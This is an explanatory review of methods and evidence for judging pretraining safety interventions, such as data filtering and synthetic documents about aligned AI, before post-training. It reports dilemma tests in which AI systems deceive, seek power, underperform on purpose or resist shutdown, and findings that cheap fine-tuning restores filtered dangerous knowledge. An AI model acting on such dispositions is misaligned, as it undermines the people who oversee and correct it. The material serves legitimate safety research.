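# Judging pretraining safety interventions before post-training is complete

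## Why does the effect of a pretraining safety intervention show up late?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies turn these networks into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude in several stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict enormous quantities of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training, which covers everything after that, teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Developers have traditionally done most of their safety work during post-training.

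Since at least 2023, researchers have also tried to intervene earlier, by changing the data or method of pretraining to make the final model safer. Such a pretraining safety intervention is hard to judge because the developer makes the change near the beginning but cares about the assistant at the end. Developers would like to know well before the end whether the change was worth making, so they are interested in early measures, which are scores computed before full post-training to predict the finished assistant's behavior. Most of the direct evidence on how well these measures predict that behavior dates from 2025 and 2026, and it is mixed.

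### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete example. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion or 32 billion weights, or parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). The institute released the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage.

Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. The Olmo team included some instructions and worked reasoning in this mix to prepare the model for post-training, so even a base model may have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text. A short extra stage teaches the model to handle long documents.

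Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. It is still trained to predict text, but it now picks up the format and manner of an assistant's reply. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts probability towards the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model is now trained on its own answers, the tendencies it brings into this stage partly determine which behaviors can be reinforced.

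The same base model can become different finished assistants. The Olmo team used one base to make both Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which replies directly.

### Ways to intervene

Filtering removes documents on a dangerous or undesirable subject. Rephrasing keeps a harmful document's content but rewrites it with context, for instance as a discussion of why the original is harmful. Tagging leaves the harmful text unchanged but adds a marker so that the model learns to tell it apart from the rest. Developers can also add refusals, which are examples of someone turning down a harmful request and explaining why. They can also add stories, articles or reports in which an AI system faces a temptation and acts well.

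These interventions differ a lot in how much of the corpus they affect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried both filtering out text about AI and adding synthetic documents about aligned AI. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, while the synthetic documents came to roughly 1% of it. In a newer variant, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted commentary into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. These first-person reflections average 53 tokens, and in them the future assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written set of values.

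Developers also have to choose when to start an intervention. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that training on only safe data for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining, then starting the interventions, often produced the safest models. With several kinds of intervention, each at several doses and starting points, the number of candidates grows quickly.

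### Knowledge and disposition

If a developer filters virology out of the pretraining data, a test on the base model can largely settle at once whether the model still knows virology. A factual question has a correct answer, and the tester can calculate how much probability the model gives to that answer without having a conversation with it. Ettinger and colleagues use the same approach when they choose pretraining data for capabilities. Small models score at chance level on many benchmarks, so the team calculates how well the model predicts the text of the right answer, which gives a usable signal much earlier.

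A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. A base model can continue the speech of an honest engineer or of a swindler, depending on the document. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as learning to simulate a huge cast of characters, or personas, and post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic, which published the work, describes the base model's version of the Assistant as "pure roleplay". On this account, a model has no settled character before post-training whose dispositions a tester could measure.

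A tester can still get a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The answers then reflect the samples as well as the model, and a different prompt might have brought out a different character. The tester is measuring what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model shows when a prompt casts it as a given character, such as an AI assistant.

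There is some evidence that the base model's characters are connected to the later assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and extracted a direction in their internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that corresponds to the default assistant character. It then pushed the activations of the matching base models along that direction and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions tended to sound like helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI seems to come later, in post-training. A good part of the assistant's character therefore already exists in the base model, but as part of human characters, and it is not yet tied to the role of an AI assistant.

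Post-training can amplify a tendency that was barely visible after pretraining. Marks and colleagues discuss the finding that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also leads it to express a wish to harm people. On their account, the insecure code is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and training on it gives more weight to malicious characters the model had already learned in pretraining. A test on the base model would have given warning only if it targeted exactly those characters.

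Post-training can also mask a tendency. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects results suggesting that safety post-training mostly adjusts the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it. If so, a treated and an untreated model might score the same after post-training and behave differently only when somebody attacks them or fine-tunes them further. The intervention's effect would then show up only after post-training had ended, and even an ordinary safety test of the finished assistant would miss it.

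Post-training can also erase much of the effect. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two sets of answers to the same prompts, one in the voice of the persona from pretraining and one that kept the original answers from public datasets. When the answers did not match the persona, the benefits of the intervention shrank. The same base model can therefore lead to either outcome, and no test of it could predict which without information about the post-training to come.

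### What one trial costs

The obvious remedy is to post-train every candidate and check the results. Whether a developer can afford this depends heavily on the kind of post-training.

Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. For the base model that gives

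6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Their supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens:

6 × 6.9 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

The parameter count cancels in the ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute, leaving 4/550, or 0.7%. Fine-tuning therefore takes around 145 H100 hours. At $2 per H100 hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, the base model costs $40,000 and the fine-tuning about $290.

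The rule somewhat underestimates the compute that fine-tuning takes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the measured GPU-hours for each stage of Olmo 3. Instruction fine-tuning on the 7B model took about two and a half times as many GPU-hours per token as pretraining. Even at that rate, the fine-tuning in the 6.9-billion-parameter study would take less than 2% of the GPU-hours of the base run.

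Reinforcement learning changes the sums. These are Morrison and colleagues' figures for the 32B reasoning model:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 100% |
| Midtraining (one of two runs) | 14,549 | 1.4% |
| Long-context extension | 23,497 | 2.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (one of two runs) | 9,015 | 0.9% |
| Preference training | 661 | 0.1% |
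| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 9.1% |

The proportion is well above nine per cent for the many interventions that take place only in midtraining, because these candidates can share a single pretraining run. Each additional candidate then requires only a midtraining run and whatever it takes to evaluate the result. In this case, reinforcement learning alone takes six to seven times as much compute as the midtraining run. Most of that compute goes to generating the model's own answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

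The table also leaves out the search for good settings. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is underdeveloped, so they need multiple experiments to find the best settings for a given base model. Across the Olmo 3 project, development took about eleven GPU-hours for every GPU-hour of reinforcement learning in a final run. A developer who gives every candidate the same settings avoids most of that work, but risks favouring whichever candidate the settings suit.

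At the frontier, post-training compute has grown further relative to pretraining. In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* listed 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training against 2.66 million of pretraining, or 0.2%. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. By February 2026, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the post-training of that coding model had used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. At that ratio, fully post-training ten midtraining variants would take more compute than ten pretraining runs.

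This is unlikely to be temporary. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, when a fixed budget is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, and the trend may not continue. Besides money, post-training can be limited by time and by compute for experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks OpenAI would have run into both constraints if it had tried to scale up post-training on a model with as much pretraining as GPT-4.5. A safety team comparing candidate interventions would be competing for the same resources.

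### What a good early measure must do

Let A and B be two candidate models, for instance an untreated model and one with documents about well-behaved AI added to its pretraining data. Each has an early score s and a score S after full post-training. Both scores are misalignment rates, so lower is better.

A developer needs at least sign agreement, meaning that s(A) − s(B) and S(A) − S(B) are both positive or both negative. If the signs differ (a sign reversal), a developer who trusted the early score has picked the worse model.

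The retained effect measures how much of the early difference is left:

retained effect = [S(A) − S(B)] / [s(A) − s(B)].

In an invented example, model A chooses the misaligned action 40% of the time before post-training and model B 10%. After post-training, the figures are 30% and 20%. The retained effect is (30 − 20)/(40 − 10), or one third, so the early scores ranked the models correctly but overstated B's advantage threefold. A value above 1 would mean that post-training amplified the difference, zero that it erased the difference, and a negative value that it reversed the ranking.

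The ratio doesn't show how each model changed. In this example, the untreated model improved by ten points and the treated one got ten points worse. If A had instead fallen to 20% and B had stayed at 10%, the retained effect would still be one third, but post-training would have improved the untreated model and left the treated one unchanged. All four numbers are therefore worth looking at. The ratio is also unreliable when the early difference is small, because a point or two of noise in the denominator can change it a lot. Pretraining is so expensive that Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so nobody knows how much two identically treated models would have differed by chance.

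With more than two candidates, their order also matters. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the candidate that scores better on the early measure also ends up better; guessing gives 50%. Rank agreement expresses the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + tau)/2.

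Suppose the invented case also includes candidates C (25% to 18%) and D (32% to 26%). The early scores then order five of the six possible pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 83% and tau is 0.67. They get only B and C the wrong way round. B had the best early score by a wide margin but C finished ahead of it, so a developer who picked the early winner would have chosen wrongly despite the respectable accuracy. An advantage of both measures is that they use only the order of the scores, so they work even when the early score is a different kind of measurement, such as a reading of internal activations. The retained effect requires the same test before and after.

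A published relative of the retained effect comes from Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Plaut trained four open-weight models first for safety and then for helpfulness, with DPO both times, and scored them on simulated tasks that involve using tools. His persistence measure is

[Safety(safety, then helpfulness) − Safety(helpfulness only)] / [Safety(safety only) − Safety(helpfulness only)],

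and it came out at 84%. The baseline is the same in both halves of the fraction, a model with helpfulness training alone, whereas the retained effect compares the untreated model with the treated one at each point in time. The setting differs too. All four models had already been through their developers' post-training, and both of Plaut's stages were further post-training, so the 84% is not an estimate of how much a change to pretraining would survive.

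## Can the removal of dangerous knowledge be measured in the base model?

Some developers remove documents about chemical and biological weapons from the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject. The obvious way to check this early is to test what the base model knows. The scores have proved fairly accurate about what the model knows at the time of the test, but they are much worse at predicting what it will know after other people train it further. They can't be used to predict whether the model will refuse a request.

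### Testing a base model's knowledge

Testers can evaluate a base model with multiple-choice questions. They write out a question with options A to D, end the text with "Answer:" and check which letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

In a fill-in test, or cloze test, the model never sees the options together. The tester puts each possible answer after the question in turn and calculates its average log probability per token:

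(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)],

where n is the length of the answer. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens.

Measuring loss on held-out text requires no questions. The loss is the same average with the sign reversed, taken over documents on the subject that the model did not see in training. A higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well and presumably knows less about the subject. Like the Olmo team's answer-likelihood scores, this measure works even for small models, but predicting medical prose differs from answering a medical question. Anthropic lists this difference among the limitations of its own tests of GRAM, an alternative to filtering.

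Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, turned loss into a more intuitive quantity. They filtered medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model they estimated how little compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text:

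slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents gave about a 30-fold slowdown, while removing only the medical tokens gave more than a 7,000-fold slowdown. Both figures grew with model size. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject it was meant to keep.

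Multiple-choice exams have a different weakness in that a model can often guess the answer from the options. WMDP-Bio, a public exam of 1,273 biology questions, serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, and that three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and called the remaining 868 the robust set. For the cloze version, they dropped 197 questions that make sense only alongside their options, such as those with "both A and D" among the answers.

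### How much filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They compiled a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers on biological threats and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in midtraining. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, so it removed only 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

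| Model | All WMDP-Bio questions | Guessable questions | Robust set | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

Average scores on four tests of general ability hardly suffered: 56.1% without filtering, 57.9% with the weak filter and 55.5% with the strong one.

Estimates of how much knowledge the filters removed depend on the test. The filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the robust set, but almost none of it on the cloze test. The cloze result is probably closer to the truth, because the robust set still contains questions that two of the three models had guessed correctly without seeing them, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice exams. But the cloze test is so hard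 that even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room to detect partial knowledge.

A higher score doesn't always mean more knowledge. In a side experiment, the team added biology papers that an AI model had rewritten to be full of errors to the training data. These papers should not have taught the filtered models any correct facts, but they often raised the models' scores. The team guesses that biology-style text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

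Anthropic's experiment had even less room to show an effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained from scratch. Accuracy on harmful-knowledge questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% (±0.4 points) to 30.8% (±0.4 points). The reported 33% reduction is relative to chance, because accuracy was originally 8.7 points above chance and fell by 2.9 points. Harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

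The same study also shows why the developer has to test the model as well as the filter. On synthetic examples, the best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 at separating harmful from harmless text. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check behind their main filter, the resulting model did slightly better at answering the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering. They think the synthetic examples were too unlike real pretraining documents.

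### Whether post-training changes the result

O'Brien and colleagues did no instruction tuning, so *Deep Ignorance* has no scores for a finished assistant. The closest evidence is a test of whether the filtered model was just unfamiliar with the exam format. The team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them went from 9.7 to 9.8 points, a retained effect of 1.0. However, this training was far narrower than real post-training.

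The comparison with other developers' models gives a better idea of how real post-training affects such scores. On the robust set, Olmo 2 7B scored 58.3% as a base model and 56.5% after its developer's instruction tuning, while Gemma 3 4B rose from 52.4% to 53.7%. On the cloze test, both models' scores rose by about two points. These changes are small compared with the nine or ten points that filtering removed.

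Rathi and Radford tested filtered models after post-training. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, and the filtered ones scored around chance on two medical exams with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. They also trained versions to chat and asked them common health questions. The models with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some of their answers were circular, and others were fluent but false.

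The base model's score is a good guide to what the assistant will know, as long as the developer compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data and the post-training data does not reintroduce the filtered subject.

However, the test measures only what the model has stored. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of scientific papers and put them to the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. When the abstract was included, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. An assistant with a search tool may therefore be able to discuss a subject even if its base model has no stored knowledge of it.

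### What happens after release

A company that keeps a model on its own servers controls what further training the model gets, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights openly. To justify a release this way, a developer needs to know how long the effect of filtering lasts under further training, which a test at release does not measure.

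The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. That is more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards withstood, but less than 0.1% of the tokens in pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and exams, which are a fairly harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real threats might be harder to collect.

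That obstacle is mostly absent for protein models because the sequences are largely public. A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns from text, by predicting hidden parts of the sequence. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, trained such models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, they had the model predict how mutations affect a protein and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

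At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed it on non-viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, while the correlation on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. These results suggest that filtering is effective and selective, and more so in larger models, though a single family of viruses accounted for most of the drop on viral proteins.

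Fine-tuning on the withheld data then brought the filtered models back to the level of the unfiltered ones, so the measurements taken at release, though correct at the time, no longer applied. The cost rose with model size, but even at 3 billion parameters it was less than $80 of computing, which I roughly estimate at under half a percent of the compute for pretraining. The team trained only one model per setting, so the trend with size is less certain than the recovery itself.

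*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides a way to check whether scores at release show which safeguard would last longest. It compares four ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a model: document filtering, token filtering, unlearning and suppression. Unlearning scrambles the model's internal handling of the subject after pretraining, while suppression uses occasional steps during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Both were applied on top of document filtering. The table gives the results at about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse each method's model was than an unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to medical questions, and the last shows how much fine-tuning it took to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

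| Method | Extra loss on medical answers at release | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The model with unlearning showed the least dangerous knowledge at release but relearned it faster than two of the others. Suppression ranked second on the early measure and lasted about fourteen times as long. The early measure ordered four of the six pairs correctly (67% pairwise accuracy). It ordered all six correctly in the smallest models, which had 113 million parameters, so it became less reliable as model size increased. Even the 2.09 million tokens are only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. By the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longer fine-tuning runs, suppression had no advantage over token filtering on the medical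 questions themselves.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice exam. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

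A model may also score low while still holding information that it does not use in its answers. Scale, an AI company, worked with Princeton University and others and reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models such as Evo 2, which works on DNA. It is hard to tell how much the filtering removed without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* paper, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and considers it insufficient on its own for models with open weights.

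### Whether an ignorant model can learn to refuse

A developer may want the assistant to decline questions on the filtered subject instead of making up answers, but a model that knows nothing about a subject might have trouble recognizing it. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new examples of both.

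The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, though its medical knowledge had been between that of the other two. Ranking the three models by medical knowledge would therefore not have predicted how well they learned to refuse.

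Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would explain why their filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Such a model can learn to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse one part of it and discuss another.

That mechanism would not help with toxicity or a willingness to assist with crimes, because these don't depend on a distinctive body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for tendencies of this kind. They tested two instruction-tuned models from another team, each with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model had a lower compliance score than the unfiltered one on plain harmful requests (0.00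 versus 0.16), but a higher score when the prompt began with examples of an assistant complying (0.85 versus 0.67). These results come from only one pair of small models.

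## What do a base model's own answers reveal about the later assistant?

To learn before post-training whether an assistant will deceive its users or resist a shutdown, testers describe a situation to the base model and look at what it writes or chooses, because a test of knowledge can't show this. In the most detailed comparison so far, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data led the base model to make far better choices, and most of the improvement survived post-training. But the same base-model scores incorrectly predicted how some of the other models would rank and when it was best to add the documents.

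### Getting an answer from a base model

Base models often fail to answer a plain question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe them repeating the question, making up more questions or supplying background instead. Testers can get answers in several ways, each of which measures something slightly different.

One way is to let the model write without giving it a request. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters and had each one write 4,096 short texts, starting from little more than the marker that separates documents. A classifier then estimated how toxic each text was. After ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity was 0.0141. The best method, which labelled each segment of the training text as good or bad and then asked the model for good text,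 reduced this to 0.0011. The team repeated the measurement during pretraining, and with this method toxicity was still falling when pretraining ended. These samples show how often a model produces unpleasant text without a request, but they don't show how an assistant would handle one.

Another option is to begin a harmful text and let the model finish it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests base models this way straight after pretraining, then tests them again after instruction tuning. Scoring is difficult because a model can fail to produce harmful text for reasons unrelated to safety. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa, a West African language. The untuned model could barely write Hausa. It had a 100% refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts, but an AI judge rated 96.2% of the refusals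 as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of the harmless prompts. An intervention that damaged a model's fluency in English could make it look safe in the same way, so anyone scoring open completions should include harmless prompts as a check.

Sample conversations in the prompt also work, and fewer than fourteen can be enough. URIAL, the method Lin and colleagues proposed, uses three fixed examples and some general instructions. With strong base models, it produced answers about as good as those of some post-trained models of the time. This fits their other main finding, that post-training changes few tokens. They took answers written by a Llama 2 chat model and checked how often its base model would have ranked the same token first at each point. It did so 77.7% of the time.

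This finding is less promising for early measures than it sounds, because many of the tokens that did change matter for safety. Most were stylistic, but they included words such as "cannot" and "sorry", and the changes were largest near the start of the answer, where a refusal usually begins. Lin and colleagues also wrote safety disclaimers into their sample conversations, so two candidates might look equally safe because both imitate those disclaimers.

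The most detailed evidence comes from forced choices. The tester writes something like "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", describes a situation, lists two actions labelled A and B, and ends the text with "Answer: (". As in a multiple-choice exam, the more probable letter counts as the model's choice. The score is

misalignment rate = misaligned choices / all questions,

averaged over several wordings of the prompt. Even a weak model gives an answer, and nobody has to judge whether a piece of writing is harmful.

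Small models often prefer the first or second option regardless of what it says, so testers ask each question in both orders. This stops the preference from favouring one kind of answer, but a strong preference still pulls the rate towards 50%, whatever the model's disposition. For example, a model that always chose A would score exactly 50%.

### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues used forced choices to compare four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Their 4,174 scenarios cover deception, power-seeking, deliberate underperformance on tests and similar risks. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current AI's values. The bad option always has some appeal for an AI with goals of its own, such as more resources or a better chance of avoiding shutdown.

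Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from existing texts about AI safety, basing 2,671 on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the scenario "AI 2027", and the other 1,503 on a textbook. For each question in the first group, the team had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The team wrote no documents for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

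One model trained on ordinary data and one on data without most text about AI. The other two trained on ordinary data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, aligned for one model and misaligned for the other. All four also read a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so that the format of the test would be familiar. Tice and colleagues then put every scenario to each base model in eight formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders). These are the misalignment rates:

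| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which was nearly as large on the textbook questions. Filtering helped about a third to a half as much. The misaligned documents made the model six points worse on the questions they came from, with almost no difference on the others.

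The two highest rates are hard to interpret because random answers would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one answer position, both as a base model and after post-training, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from ignoring the options' content. Ignoring the content can't explain the 9% rate, because a model can score that low only by consistently telling the two kinds of action apart.

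### The same models after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples followed by preference training. This was based on the Olmo 3 recipe but left out reinforcement learning. They asked the questions again in chat format, using several system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The table gives misalignment rates for two of these prompts: "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording used for the base models, and one that describes the assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH).

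| Post-trained model | Articles, "AI assistant" | Articles, HHH | Textbook, "AI assistant" | Textbook, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 41.0% | 33.5% | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 31.4% | 27.7% | 25.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 26.8% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 12.4% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

The aligned documents kept most of their effect. On the article questions with the "AI assistant" prompt, the retained effect is

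(41.0 − 12.4) / (44.7 − 9.2) = 28.6 / 35.5 = 0.81.

With the HHH prompt it is 0.68. The gap narrowed because post-training somewhat improved the unfiltered model, which had started poorly on these questions. Post-training did not improve the model with aligned documents, which had started best and went from 9.2% to 9.3% with the HHH prompt and to 12.4% with the other prompt.

The model with misaligned documents had the worst base score, yet after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model with every system prompt, on both sets of questions. That reversal might be chance, since the two models' base scores were only six points apart on one set of questions and half a point on the other. The reversal against the filtered model is harder to attribute to chance. On the article questions, the filtered model was 20 points ahead before post-training and 7 points behind after it (with the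 HHH prompt), which makes the retained effect −0.34. A developer choosing between filtering and doing nothing would still have chosen correctly from the base scores, as would one looking for the best of the four models. The base scores ordered four of the six pairs correctly.

Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal. Tice and colleagues also tested the models every 2,000 steps during midtraining, or roughly every 8.4 billion tokens. This model's misalignment rate dropped substantially over the first interval, even though the proportion of misaligned documents in its data stayed the same, so at least part of the change began before post-training. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain the drop. In most of the other models, the rate settled early in midtraining, so a developer may be able to take the base score without finishing the run.

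One hypothesis is that a model must have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Tice and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a balanced curriculum with one in which the share of misaligned data rises during pretraining, and fine-tunes both sets of models on aligned examples only. The models trained with the rising share were then less likely to give misaligned completions when prompted for them. This is only partial support, because more misaligned data late in training helped in that study, while late misaligned documents did lasting harm in the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

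### When the documents go in

The evidence on late documents comes from further versions of the models, for which Tice and colleagues changed only when the synthetic documents were added. Some models trained on them only during midtraining. Others finished midtraining without them and then trained on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from ordinary midtraining data. Both groups trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the original models.

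The documents had a stronger effect on the base models when they were introduced later in training. On the article questions, the misalignment rate was 9.2% with aligned documents throughout training, 6.0% with them only in midtraining, and 0.9% with them only at the very end. With misaligned documents, the rates were 50.8%, 67.2% and 73.5%, in the same order.

After post-training the order was different. Without any system prompt describing the assistant, the rates for aligned documents were 13.2% (throughout), 24.2% (midtraining only) and 15.2% (at the end). The difference between throughout and at the end is too small to mean much, and it almost vanishes with the HHH prompt (9.3% and 9.4%). The midtraining version did worst with every system prompt, although its base model had scored better than the one with documents throughout. In a parallel set of models trained on filtered data, adding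 documents at the end worked best with no description of the assistant, while adding them throughout worked best with the HHH prompt.

The retained effects, all measured against the unfiltered model on the article questions, show how differently post-training treated the interventions:

| Intervention | No description | "AI assistant" | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
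| Aligned documents in midtraining | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | −1.31 | −2.33 | −2.07 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Only the model that saw misaligned documents from the beginning reversed. The exact values in that row mean little because the early difference was so small. But the reversal isn't a general consequence of training on misaligned documents, since the late versions began far worse than the unfiltered model and remained 6 to 11 points worse.

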